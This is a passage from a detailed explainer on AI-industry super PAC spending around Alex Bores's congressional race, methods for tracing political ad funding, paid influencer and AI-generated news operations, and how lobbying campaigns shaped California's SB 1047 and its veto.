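Bores responded to the Palantir ads by saying he had quit over the company's ICE contract. He had given the same account in 2022, before Leading the Future existed: "I never did any of that work and I objected to it internally." He said he left "when they made the decision to renew" without the safeguards he had recommended.

The dates don't fit this perfectly. Bores left in March 2019, and ICE renewed the contract in August. His spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, told City & State that he had expected the renewal. Palantir may also have decided to renew months before the contract was signed, in which case the 2022 version could be accurate. But people inside and outside the company had called on it to drop the contract well before he left, and he gave few details about his objections beyond saying he had raised them with colleagues.

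Bores had also lined up another job before he resigned, at Merlon.ai, which made anti-money-laundering software for banks. Many people who leave a job on principle still need a salary, so this is weak evidence about his motives. Cass said Bores had turned down an offer of stock options and refused to sign a non-disclosure agreement. If so, leaving cost him a lot of money, because Palantir's value later rose enormously.

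His explanation is plausible, and he gave it years before the ads appeared, though he was already running for office when he did. Nobody else can confirm how much the contract influenced his decision. His reason for leaving also has little bearing on the ads' central claim, because even if he left only for a better job at Merlon.ai, that wouldn't mean he had built anything for ICE.

### The cease-and-desist letter

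Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter the weekend after the January ad appeared. In it, the campaign denied that he had "ever enabled, worked for, or profited from supporting ICE" and said Think Big's claim damaged his professional reputation as well as his campaign. The campaign also accused Think Big of buying the airtime so late on Friday that stations couldn't pull the ad before Monday.

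The denial went slightly further than the evidence supports. "Worked for" and "profited from" are factual claims, but whether a senior employee of an ICE contractor "enabled" ICE depends on what one thinks he owed the public. A voter could accept everything Bores said about his projects and still think he enabled ICE.

The group didn't back down, and Vlasto accused Bores of hypocrisy, saying his record showed "years spent working inside the very systems he attacks." That is a fair comment on Bores's employment, but it doesn't address the complaint, which was about what he had built and sold.

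The campaign also wrote to the television stations, which are free to refuse a super PAC's ad. City & State couldn't tell whether any station planned to take the ad down, and none appears to have announced doing so. Think Big's spending on the Palantir attack roughly tripled in the few weeks after the letter. A defamation suit would have required proof of actual malice.

### Joe Lonsdale's money

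Bores in turn accused Leading the Future of hypocrisy. The network was attacking him for having worked at Palantir, but its reported backers included Joe Lonsdale, a Trump supporter who co-founded the company.

Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given money to American Mission, the network's arm for Republican races, not to Think Big. The filings seem to support his account. According to Developments Today's *The Campaign Against a Former Employee*, which summarises Fast Company's reporting, Lonsdale's company was the only donor to American Mission apart from Leading the Future.

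Vlasto's distinction is real but makes little practical difference. Leading the Future funds both American Mission and Think Big, so each dollar that Lonsdale gives to American Mission frees a dollar of the network's other money for Think Big. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's gift to Public First Action, which the group couldn't spend on federal elections but which could free other money for them.

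Bores overstated his case too. He told Fast Company that "the cofounder of Palantir" had started the super PAC, but Lonsdale was only one of several early backers. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the Brockmans gave far more. Palantir's current executives weren't among the donors. Wright's article originally got this wrong, and CNN corrected it.

Lonsdale's involvement is good evidence that the network had no deep objection to Palantir's work for ICE, but it doesn't show whether the ad's accusation about Bores's work was true. The claim that he built ICE's technology was unsupported, regardless of who paid for the ad.

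### "Bought and sold"

By June, Think Big was attacking Bores on a new theme, saying that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. Fortune (2026) describes the ad airing during a televised debate, in a commercial break where three of the five ads were about him.

The network was referring to Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. Vlasto told Brown and colleagues that Anthropic, its investors and the "dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Much of this was accurate. By mid-June, groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million supporting Bores, and Think Big had spent $7.6 million opposing him.

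But "bought" suggests that Bores changed his position for money, and the order of events makes that unlikely. The legislature passed his bill in June 2025, when Anthropic had no official position on it and one of the company's co-founders was publicly criticising it. An Anthropic-backed group's first reported spending for him came eight months later, after Think Big's attacks had started. A week before that spending, Bores had published an AI plan that included a tax on large AI companies, presumably including Anthropic.

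A fairer description is that companies and investors with a stake in AI regulation were helping a candidate who already agreed with them. That can still be a problem, because a member of Congress may feel indebted to whoever paid for the campaign. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, objected even to this version, saying that his organisation had raised $30 million from non-profit groups before Anthropic gave it $20 million. "It's two philosophical movements fighting it out," he said, though he conceded that both had wealthy supporters.

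Bores's rivals also used the argument about Anthropic. Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, told him at a debate that he was caught in "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic."

### The ads for Bores

The first large sum on Bores's side came from Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Public First network's arm for Democrats. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported on 19 February that the PAC was spending $450,000 to support him. By 10 June its spending on the race had reached $3.94 million, according to an FEC filing.

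Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged about another $3.5 million. A newer super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, spent $250,000 on two videos. Wimbish reported in The American Prospect that progressive groups were funding the PAC to counter the AI industry's spending.

Many of these ads were about the ads against Bores. Guardrails Alliance said in its videos that "AI oligarchs" and one of Trump's biggest donors were spending millions to stop him. "Oligarchs" is an insult, but the evidence supports the rest. Think Big did spend millions, and Brown and colleagues describe Andreessen, Lonsdale and the OpenAI president Greg Brockman as major Trump donors.

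An ad shown during the June debate went further. A robotic voice introduced itself as an AI super PAC "funded by Trump's megadonors" and said its purpose was to destroy Bores. The description of the donors was fair, but the ad exaggerated the super PAC's purpose. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, two months before Bores announced his first day of congressional fundraising. Most of its money went to supporting candidates elsewhere, though it spent almost its entire attack budget on him.

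More seriously, a viewer who knew only the robotic-voiced ad would have thought the AI industry was all on one side of the race, because the ad omitted the AI money on the other side. By mid-June, groups backed by AI money were spending more for Bores than against him.

Another ad in the same break presented Bores as a champion of the working class, which is a value judgement. His own campaign's claim that he had "passed the strongest AI safety law in the country" is easier to check. In June 2026 this was defensible but generous, since New York's amended law is only a little stricter than California's. An earlier version was much stronger, but Bores lost it in negotiations with Hochul.

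Larsen blamed "OpenAI's threats" for his decision to get involved, although Brockman had given to the network as an individual.

### The spending and the result

Democrats voted on 23 June 2026. Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, beat Bores by 39.1 percent to 35 percent, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, a digest of reporting by The Verge. Schlossberg was a distant third.

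Early on, the attacks had the field almost to themselves. By the end, Bores's supporters had outspent Think Big by more than two to one:

| Date | Spent against Bores | Spent for Bores by groups favouring AI regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2026 | $1.1 million | $450,000 |
| 17 June 2026 | $7.6 million | More than $10 million |
| Final total | $8.15 million | $19.26 million |

The final figures add up to $27.41 million, about $6 million more than Sledge counted for the Leading the Future and Public First networks. The larger total appears to include groups outside those networks. Larsen's pledge and the Guardrails Alliance videos could account for more than half of the difference.

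The two-to-one comparison also leaves out money unrelated to AI. Rogelberg reports that former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support Lasher. If the attacks on Bores mainly helped Lasher, his closest rival, then about $18 million of outside money favoured Lasher and about $19 million favoured Bores. The result is therefore hard to treat as proof that a small attack budget beat a large supportive one.

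It is also unclear whether the Palantir ads changed the outcome. The margin was only four points, so $8 million of attacks might have made the difference. But Lasher had been the favourite, and nobody has published a study that separates the effect of the ads from other factors, including the large sums spent in Bores's defence.

Leading the Future's campaign did not produce a winner who opposed AI regulation. Lasher had supported the RAISE Act and promised to pursue much the same agenda in Congress. Before the vote, Carson had said that his side would win either way and that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too." On election night, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

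## How the campaigns are traced, and what stays hidden

Think Big had to report its spending against Alex Bores to the FEC, so anyone can look up the amounts. An ad about a bill usually leaves less of a record. If it names no federal candidate, its sponsor generally doesn't have to report the spending to the FEC, and researchers have to piece the campaign together from online ad archives, television stations' paperwork, lobbying reports and saved web pages.

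### Ad libraries

Meta and Google each keep a public ad library. An entry for a political ad typically shows the ad, the dates it ran, the sponsor's name, and ranges for its cost and the number of times it appeared on screen. Meta keeps these entries for seven years, so the AI Alliance's ads against the RAISE Act should be available until 2032.

The ranges make totals imprecise. If a group runs 40 ads that each cost "$100 to $199", it has spent between $4,000 and $7,960. This is why Field could only estimate that the Alliance spent between $17,000 and $25,000. The view counts are also easy to misread, because someone who sees an ad five times adds five to the count.

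The sponsor's name on an ad is the one the advertiser declared. The platforms check the identity of political advertisers, but not who gave them the money. A parent in California who saw the name "American Innovators Network" under an ad wouldn't have learned that Andreessen Horowitz was one of its partners. The name "AI Alliance" also doesn't show whether any of the group's member universities knew about its ads.

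Meta's ad library includes ads about social issues, so an ad against a bill belongs in it. Google's US archive mainly covers ads that feature a candidate, an officeholder, a party or a ballot measure, so an ad that attacks a bill without naming a politician could be missing even if its sponsor followed every rule.

### From a donor to an ad

Super PACs have to give the FEC much more detail. They must name everyone who gives them more than $200 in a year and everyone they pay more than $200. When they run an ad for or against a candidate, they must also report the candidate's name, the cost and the company they paid, usually within a day or two.

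Campaign Legal Center (2026) followed Leading the Future's money through these reports for a complaint it filed with the FEC in May. Its figures, which run to late April, make it possible to trace a donation most of the way to an ad:

1. Greg Brockman gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future. The committee's list of donors includes his name and the amount.
2. Leading the Future gave $10 million to Think Big. Both committees had to report this, so their reports can be compared.
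3. Think Big paid about $6.5 million to a company called Lantern Production Consultants for services including polling, direct mail and television advertising.
4. Lantern presumably paid other firms to make and place the ads. No FEC report names them.
5. An ad saying that Ben McAdams, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Utah, "fought back against MAGA" appeared in Google's ad library, with Think Big as the sponsor.

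By April, Leading the Future had not reported buying any election ads in its own name, so a search for ads under that name alone would have found none.

Brockman and his wife Anna had given a third of the money Leading the Future had raised, and Leading the Future had supplied about 95 percent of Think Big's. An estimated 32 cents of every dollar Think Big had received therefore came from the Brockmans. The filings can't show whether Brockman's money paid for the McAdams ad, because Leading the Future pooled its donations.

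Even official filings are easy to misread. According to both the complaint and Koltai's study for Bellingcat, a few investors spent more than $125 million on the network. The donations listed in the complaint add up to $125.1 million, but they include $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and $25 million each from its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. When a partnership gives money, a committee can list the gift under the partnership's name and then list each partner's share separately, so adding up every line would count the money twice.

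That is probably what happened here. If the firm's $50 million is counted once, the total falls to $75.1 million. This matches the $50.1 million that Leading the Future reported for 2025 plus the $25 million that it raised in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios. So the gap between $75 million and $125 million needn't mean that $50 million went somewhere secret. (The network's own, higher figure of $140 million is a different matter. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article about the network, describes it as "contributions and commitments", which means that it includes pledges.)

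### The Delaware companies

Think Big had paid 96.8 percent of its spending to Lantern by late April. American Mission, its Republican counterpart, paid about 94 percent of its spending to another company, Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and used the address of a mail centre in Nevada. Campaign Legal Center found no website for either, and no clients outside the Leading the Future network.

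The Intercept found that the amount the network had routed through the two companies had grown to more than $30 million by late October. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of that analysis, gives $21.3 million for Lantern and $17.4 million for Summit Ridge, or $38.7 million in total.

These companies conceal who received the money, not who gave it. That matters less to a voter who wants to know who is behind an ad, but it makes violations of campaign rules harder to detect. A super PAC can break the rule on independence from candidates by sharing a consultant with a candidate's campaign, and outsiders can't check for this if they don't know who the super PAC's consultants are. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at Campaign Legal Center, told The Intercept that the firms doing the work may not want the public to know about it.

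Campaign Legal Center argues that the arrangement is illegal. A political committee that hires a media firm doesn't normally have to list everyone the firm pays. The FEC established this in a 1983 opinion about Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, but it relied on three facts about the media firm:

- It was separate from the campaign and shared no staff with it.
- It had negotiated its contract at arm's length.
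- It expected to have other clients.

Lantern and Summit Ridge look very different from that firm. The complaint also cites cases in which the FEC acted against committees that hid payments behind a vendor. In one, the Louisiana Senate candidate Woody Jenkins used a phone-bank company with ties to the white supremacist David Duke, and paid it through his media firm to keep the phone-bank company's name out of his reports.

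But the evidence against the AI super PACs is circumstantial. Jenkins admitted why he had hidden the payments, while nobody at Lantern or Summit Ridge has made a comparable admission. The law is also less settled than the complaint suggests. In a footnote, Campaign Legal Center acknowledges that three FEC commissioners took a narrower view in 2022, when they voted to dismiss its complaint accusing Donald Trump's 2020 campaign committees of sending more than $750 million through two firms tied to the campaign. The commissioners thought that a committee had to name the later recipients only if the first was "merely a conduit". On that view, the AI super PACs might have a good defence if Lantern and Summit Ridge planned the ads and supervised the firms that made them.

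Leading the Future didn't respond to The Intercept, but it had earlier told Wired that its tactics were legal. The FEC may not settle the question soon because, as of late October, it had too few commissioners to act on complaints.

### If the donor had used a middleman

Brockman gave the $12.5 million in his own name. If he had instead given it to Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4) arm, and it had passed the money to Think Big, Think Big would have had to name Build American AI as the donor, but normally not Brockman. The non-profit's annual tax return would eventually have shown its total income, but the public version leaves out donors' names.

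In the network that supported Bores, Public First Action gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC, according to Koltai. FEC reports list Public First Action as the source of both sums. The public knows about Anthropic's gifts to the group because Anthropic announced them.

Disclosure depends heavily on which way the money moves. A super PAC has to report a payment it makes to a non-profit, but when a non-profit gives to a super PAC, the original donors can stay anonymous.

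Suppose Brockman had donated through a new Delaware company instead. The filing would have named the company, and Delaware doesn't publish a list of companies' owners. Sometimes the name identifies the owner, as with the $250,000 that American Mission received from Lonsdale Enterprises, but a company called Blue Heron Holdings could belong to anyone. Federal law forbids donating in someone else's name, so using a company purely to hide a donor would be illegal. That purpose is hard to prove, though, especially if the company also does some real business.

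If Build American AI buys an issue ad itself, the FEC generally receives no report about it, and an ad library shows only the group's name.

Some ads are never traced to their funders. *CLC Alleges Dark Money Group Illegally Concealed Donors* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) describes a non-profit that appeared during Missouri's 2022 Republican Senate primary, spent more than $600,000 on an ad and then went dormant. Four years later, it was still unclear who had paid for the ad.

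### Bellingcat's study of video ads

Koltai studied more than 300 online video campaigns using ad libraries and federal filings. She found her examples by searching Google's ad library for political video ads shown in the United States between 1 January and 23 October, and used FEC reports to connect each sponsor to its funders.

Searching the ad library for "artificial intelligence" would have missed many of the ads, because they often don't mention AI. You need the sponsor's name to find them, and names like Think Big or Jobs and Democracy PAC don't suggest AI either. You can get the names from the filings and then search for them in the library.

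Both networks adapted their messages to their target voters. Leading the Future's money promoted both McAdams and a Texan "MAGA warrior". The Public First network supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred in Texas, with ads that were friendly to Trump or critical of him depending on the audience. None of these four ads mentioned AI.

Viewers couldn't have guessed from the ads what the sponsors wanted from Congress. A Democrat who liked the McAdams ad might have been surprised to learn that the same donors were paying to promote a MAGA warrior. But the ads aren't deceptive in the way that a false claim about a bill is. Each may be accurate about its candidate, and super PACs of all kinds talk about whatever they think will win votes.

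The study covers only election ads in online video, so it doesn't show how often AI came up in the networks' mailers or television spots. It also leaves out Build American AI's issue ads, which openly campaigned for a national AI standard and would give a very different impression of how often the industry talks about AI.

### Station files, lobbying reports and archived pages

Television and radio stations have to post records of the political ads they sell. For an ad about a federal candidate or a national issue, the file shows who bought the time, what it cost and when the ad was due to run, and it lists the sponsor's officers or directors. Orders usually also name the agency that placed the ad. A patient researcher could therefore search the files of stations in Manhattan or Utah to recover some of the details that the payments to Lantern hide.

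These files don't usually include the ad's wording, and the disclosure rules don't cover most streaming services. The rules also require less for ads about state bills. A station has to disclose the price of an ad about a bill in Congress, because the bill is a national issue. For an ad about a bill in Sacramento or Albany, the station may only have to identify the sponsor and its leaders.

Lobbying reports are better for state bills but less precise about money. In California, an organization that employs lobbyists reports every quarter how much it spent and which bills it tried to influence, but it doesn't divide the total among the bills, so TechNet's reports can't show how much it spent on AB 1064. New York requires reports every two months and also counts appeals to the public to contact legislators as lobbying, so its reports include some campaigns that would otherwise look like ordinary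 advertising. Neither state's reports record what lobbyists told legislators in private.

Campaign websites can change or disappear overnight. Services such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine save dated copies, which are especially useful when a bill changes every few weeks. But no archive saves every page, and a copy doesn't show how many people read the original.

Reporters depend on leaks and interviews for the rest. An influencer can hand over a script, and a consultant can explain who hired whom, though either may know only part of the story or have a grudge against the client. This information matters most when a message doesn't look like an ad.

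### Influencers paid to warn about China

In May 2026, the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that Build American AI was funding a social media influencer campaign. It began with lifestyle influencers promoting the American AI industry. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, influencers were also meant to warn that China's progress in AI could threaten Americans' jobs, private data and national security.

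*The Influence Machine* adds that the campaign wanted influencers with "left-of-center" audiences, including those who made "lifestyle and family" videos. One sample message ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" To followers, the message would have looked like a personal opinion. A Republican operative answered Wired's questions on behalf of Build American AI.

The Tech Oversight Project, which supports regulation, called the videos "undisclosed influencer ads" in its press release *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). The title is imprecise about the funding, because the known donors were OpenAI's president and a Palantir co-founder, not the companies themselves.

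Ad libraries are almost useless for tracing campaigns that pay influencers. Meta can record the sale when a group buys an ad on Instagram, but if the group pays an influencer instead, Meta sees an ordinary post. The law requires influencers to disclose that a company is paying them to praise its products, but it is much less certain that they have to disclose payment for an opinion on AI policy.

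Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) later found another way to detect paid posts, by following the links that influencers shared on X. Many of the links briefly passed through the same tracking address before reaching the promoted article, and some of those arrived with a tag naming "urban_legend" as the source of the visitor. Urban Legend is a marketing company, and an archived copy of its website code contained terms under which it paid influencers for clicks or sign-ups.

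Philip Dowdell, who wrote the article, found more than 8,000 posts with such links, most of them unrelated to AI. He identified at least two dozen campaigns about AI and more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid to take part. One of the posts was labeled as an ad and mentioned Build American AI. Urban Legend declined to comment.

The links are good evidence that Urban Legend organized the campaigns, but they don't show who hired it. One post isn't enough to attribute all two dozen campaigns to Build American AI. Many of the promoted articles attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", and it would be odd for Build American AI to pay for that, since it is linked to OpenAI's president. Other campaigns promoted work by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a separate group that supports Trump's AI agenda. Three of the articles argued for caution about AI. Urban Legend evidently had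 several clients with different aims.

### The Acutus news site

In April 2026, a reporter called Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode, the advocacy group that had supported the RAISE Act, to ask for a written interview for a story about an AI bill in Tennessee. He said he worked for The Wire by Acutus, a news site that had published 94 articles since the end of December without naming an editor or a reporter.

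Calvin sent the email to Tyler Johnston. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (2026), Johnston concluded that Chen was almost certainly software. An AI-text detector classified 69 percent of the site's articles as entirely AI-generated and another 28 percent as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's code was stronger evidence. It contained a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a box for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. The site's editing records, which were open to anyone who knew the address, showed that an automated reviewer had marked 42 of the articles as needing revision and that Acutus had published them anyway.

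The article's other main claim, that Leading the Future appeared to be funding the site, depends on a longer chain:

1. Only four posts on X linked to Acutus, and Patrick Hynes had written or shared two of them. Hynes runs a public relations firm, Novus Public Affairs.
2. Acutus published articles that suited some of Novus's clients, and it quoted Hynes as an expert.
3. Novus lists Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, as a client.
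4. Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future.
5. About 15 percent of the articles were about AI, and they tended to make arguments similar to Leading the Future's.

The first two points are reasonable evidence that Novus was involved with the site. The evidence linking the site to Leading the Future is much weaker. Targeted Victory has other clients, so even if it did commission articles from Novus, it might have done so for one of them. Most of the site's articles weren't about AI. Many favoured drug companies, the cryptocurrency industry or Republican Senate candidates, as you would expect if a public relations firm were using the site for whoever hired it.

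Johnston doesn't produce a contract or a record of payment, and he hedges the claim with "If I'm right". Futurism described the links as "not a smoking gun". Some later accounts left out these caveats. QuitGPT, a campaign that urges politicians to refuse the network's money, lists "Funding Acutus" among the things Leading the Future has "allegedly" done. The list appears on its page *Bleeding the Future* and links to Johnston's article as evidence.

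Johnston isn't neutral. His outlet, Model Republic, has ties to The Midas Project, a watchdog group that often criticises OpenAI. He also writes that an anonymous account connected with the same political operation had targeted him. Readers can check much of what he found in the site's code, but they can't check his inference about the money.

Leading the Future and OpenAI both distanced themselves from Acutus, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). As of early August, the site was still online but had published nothing since Johnston's story.

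Federal filings couldn't easily settle whether Leading the Future had anything to do with Acutus. If Think Big or American Mission had paid for articles, its report would probably have named only Lantern or Summit Ridge. If Build American AI had paid, there might be no public report. The lack of a recorded payment to Novus is therefore weak evidence that Leading the Future had no connection to Acutus, though it isn't evidence of a connection either.

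### The "Jonathan Doomer" account

The most serious accusation concerns an X account called @JonathanDoomer ("doomer" is a mocking name for someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe). Two weeks before an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the account responded to a warning about AI by posting a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911".

Lorenz and Johnston investigated the account together. According to Obsolete, a publication about the AI industry, they connected Build American AI to both @JonathanDoomer and "Doomers are dumb", an account on the other side of the argument. If they are right, a group that wants less regulation was linked to an account posing as one of its most extreme opponents. Obsolete also notes that people associated with the super PAC had blamed inflammatory language like that account's for the attacks on Altman.

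The Tech Oversight Project went further in a newsletter headlined *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*. The headline combines several claims that need different evidence. The posts were public. The connection to Build American AI is a finding by two reporters, one of whom has been in a long dispute with the network. Showing that the group *funded* the posts would require a payment record or a witness. A "false flag" also requires an intention to make people believe that real critics of AI were calling for violence. An account with such a name could have been a crude parody, although a parody can mislead people who see a single post out of context.

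Leading the Future's response to this account is less clear than its response to Acutus. Plagiarism Today reports that the network and OpenAI distanced themselves from "similar operations" as well as Acutus, but doesn't say whether those included this account. Reporters have linked the account to Build American AI, but the published evidence doesn't show that the group paid for calls to violence.

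Johnston had also found sexualised bot accounts boosting posts connected with groups that Leading the Future supports. Anyone can buy bots cheaply, including an overzealous supporter or someone who wants to embarrass the network, so the accounts are weak evidence of who paid for them.

### What the records can't show

An ad library can show that a group ran an ad, but not whether the ad was true. The entries for an ad saying that the RAISE Act covered every startup and an ad quoting the act's $100 million threshold would differ only in the ads' wording.

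Messages sent directly to voters are even harder to check. Think Big's reports list payments for text messages and direct mail, but not what the messages said. The wording survives only if a recipient keeps the message, and most people throw away political mail. Phone calls, such as the ones to lawmakers' offices that Build American AI planned, leave even less of a record.

Ad libraries miss an unknown number of political ads, because platforms rely partly on advertisers to declare that an ad is political and don't catch everyone who fails to. Their counts, including the one for ads against AB 1064, are therefore best treated as minimums. The FEC's figures for the Bores race are much more complete, because super PACs had to report every ad that supported or opposed him.

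National totals can also miss spending on state elections. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) reported that AI-focused committees had spent $55.5 million by August, but that figure covered only federal races. A few weeks later, a new political group linked to the AI industry was paying for ads in the Democratic primary for Delaware attorney general, according to *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026). Spending like this appears in state records, and states differ in what they require groups to disclose and how easy their records are to search.

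Stations have to keep their political files for only two years, so a station that sold airtime for an ad against SB 1047 in August 2024 could have deleted the paperwork by September 2026.

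## What the campaigns changed in the legislation

A campaign against a bill can change the bill's text, persuade a legislature or governor to reject it, or deter legislators from proposing similar bills later. Each effect leaves a different kind of evidence.

An ad can change a bill's text even if its claim is false. For example, if an ad wrongly claims that an AI bill covers bakeries, the bill's author may add a clause exempting them. The best evidence for this kind of effect is an amendment that addresses one particular claim, along with the author's explanation for it. It is harder to show that a campaign changed a decision. Evidence could include a governor giving reasons that only the campaign had put forward, or a legislator who switched sides and said why. Deterrence is the hardest to show because a bill that nobody writes leaves no record. The evidence would have to come from legislators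 who admit to dropping a bill because of the campaigns, or from a drop in new bills where the campaigns spent money and not elsewhere.

Timing alone proves little. While the ads ran, lobbyists, academics and members of Congress were all pressing the same legislators and governors.

### The August amendments to SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener announced his last big set of amendments to SB 1047 on 15 August 2024. Several of them dealt with provisions that opponents had been attacking all summer:

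| What opponents had claimed | What changed in August |
|---|---|
| Developers must prove that a model can't cause harm | "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" |
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | The penalty of perjury went, leaving civil penalties for false statements |
| The "kill switch" would end open models | The shutdown duty covered only models "controlled by a developer" |
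| The bill covers fine-tuning "regardless of training costs" | Nobody became a developer by spending less than $10 million on fine-tuning |

The perjury amendment is the clearest case of a false claim changing the bill. In his announcement, Wiener said that opponents had misrepresented the provision, but he removed it anyway because a civil penalty would deter lying well enough. Brookings thought the change might not make much difference, since prosecutors rarely win perjury cases.

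The new standard of care mattered more. Brookings judged that the false claim about proving safety "likely played a role" in the change, which probably reduced rigour in safety and increased legal certainty. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, gave two other reasons: models can behave in unexpected ways, and "reasonable care" is the most common standard in existing liability law. Andreessen Horowitz had also fairly complained two weeks earlier that the old standard was vague. Both the false claim and the fair complaint were about the wording of the old standard, so the amendment can't show which of them influenced legislators.

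The other two changes in the table fixed real drafting defects. A campaign deserves some credit for that, even if it exaggerated the defects.

According to Brookings, the most important amendment was another one, which stopped the attorney general from suing over negligent safety practices before any harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic had asked for it in a letter to Wiener. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, reported that the legislature had adopted several of Anthropic's recommendations, including weaker liability. So the amendment that weakened the bill most came from direct lobbying by Anthropic, which later funded the side that favours regulation.

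### How the claims reached Congress

On 7 August, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener opposing the bill. Her letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), contains several of the campaign's claims in a new form.

Lofgren wrote that kill switches would let developers turn off an AI system "at any time", and that no entrepreneur would build a product on such a system. The Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li made a different objection, that developers can't shut down a model other people have downloaded. Lofgren's objection is weaker, because a company that sells access to a model on its own servers can already cut off its customers, and thousands of entrepreneurs build on such models anyway.

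She also wrote that the bill would hold a model's original developer "liable for a party misusing their technology downstream". This omits the bill's limits on liability, which the a16z partner Anjney Midha had also omitted in June. And she warned that companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions", although the place of incorporation made no difference under the bill.

She also claimed that the bill required firms to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) "which does not yet exist", a point that had not been prominent in the campaign. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a co-sponsor of the bill, argued in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill didn't make the guidance compulsory and that NIST had released some in July. Gandhi was right on the first point, because under the final text developers only had to "consider" such guidance. But Gandhi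 made the July document sound more settled than it was. Wiener (2024) acknowledged in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that it was a draft.

Wiener also told Lofgren the bill was "clear" that developers had no duty to shut down models they no longer possessed, but the text was unclear on this until he amended it a few days later.

On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their objection that it was "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do with their products". This was a milder version of the claim that developers had to prove misuse impossible, but the bill had never required complete control.

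Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, then called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Fortune (2024) reported that she and the other members sided with Li, whose op-ed had warned about the kill switch. Fortune also mentioned that Pelosi may have had a personal motive, since Wiener was interested in her seat and might have had to run against her daughter.

Business groups drew on these letters. CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, presented Li's op-ed and Lofgren's first letter in one article on 9 August. Later that month, *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from the trade association NetChoice and its allies, cited the House members' letter. By then, a governor's aide reading the file would have found the same objections from a famous scientist, eight members of Congress and a business coalition, and might have thought they were independent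 opinions.

Gandhi thought that the members' inaccuracies "clearly echo" industry talking points. The inaccuracies do resemble those talking points, but that doesn't show where the members got their views. In a letter to the speaker of the California Assembly on 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) credited the science committee's own staff, who consulted academics and officials as well as companies.

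That letter is also the best evidence of how much the errors mattered. After the corrections, Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo praised Wiener's "great improvements" and said nothing more about kill switches, but they still opposed the bill. They now argued that the science of AI safety was too immature for such a law and that Congress should handle the subject. They accepted that the bill might cover only a few large firms, but feared those firms would gain influence over their regulators.

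### Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047

The legislature passed SB 1047 easily despite the campaign against it. Governor Newsom then vetoed the bill, as the campaigners wanted, but his reasons were mostly different from theirs.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mainly objected that the bill focused "only on the most expensive and large-scale models" and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Andreessen Horowitz had argued almost the reverse, that the bill would soon cover too many small developers, so Newsom probably did not believe the firm's claim. He also didn't mention jail, proof of safety, kill switches or open models.

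Newsom also rejected two arguments that opponents often made. He agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

He did agree with opponents on other points. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public. He criticised the bill for regulating large models without asking whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings. Y Combinator had made the related argument that the law should deal with people who misuse a model. Brookings considered this a disagreement about how to regulate technology, not a misreading of the bill.

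Newsom's argument most closely matches that of the members of Congress. Lofgren had written that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the bill lacked "a sound evidentiary basis". Newsom described AI as "a technology still in its infancy" and wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". "Still in its infancy" is a cliché he could have picked up anywhere, but the argument is the same. If the claims in the industry's campaign influenced him, they probably did so indirectly, by helping to make opposition respectable among Democrats.

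A veto message is also a public justification, and may leave out reasons a governor would rather not give. Newsom's later conduct suggests his stated objection wasn't the whole explanation. A year later he signed SB 53, which also puts its main duties on the largest developers. He may have changed his mind after reading the report of an expert group he had appointed, co-led by Li. Or he may have cared more about the earlier bill's liability rules than his message suggested.

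Some of the pressure on him came from outside the industry-funded campaign. Mozilla, the non-profit-owned maker of the Firefox browser, opposed the bill because of its likely effect on open models. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call that the organisation favoured AI regulation in general.

### The "total ban" in the AB 1064 veto

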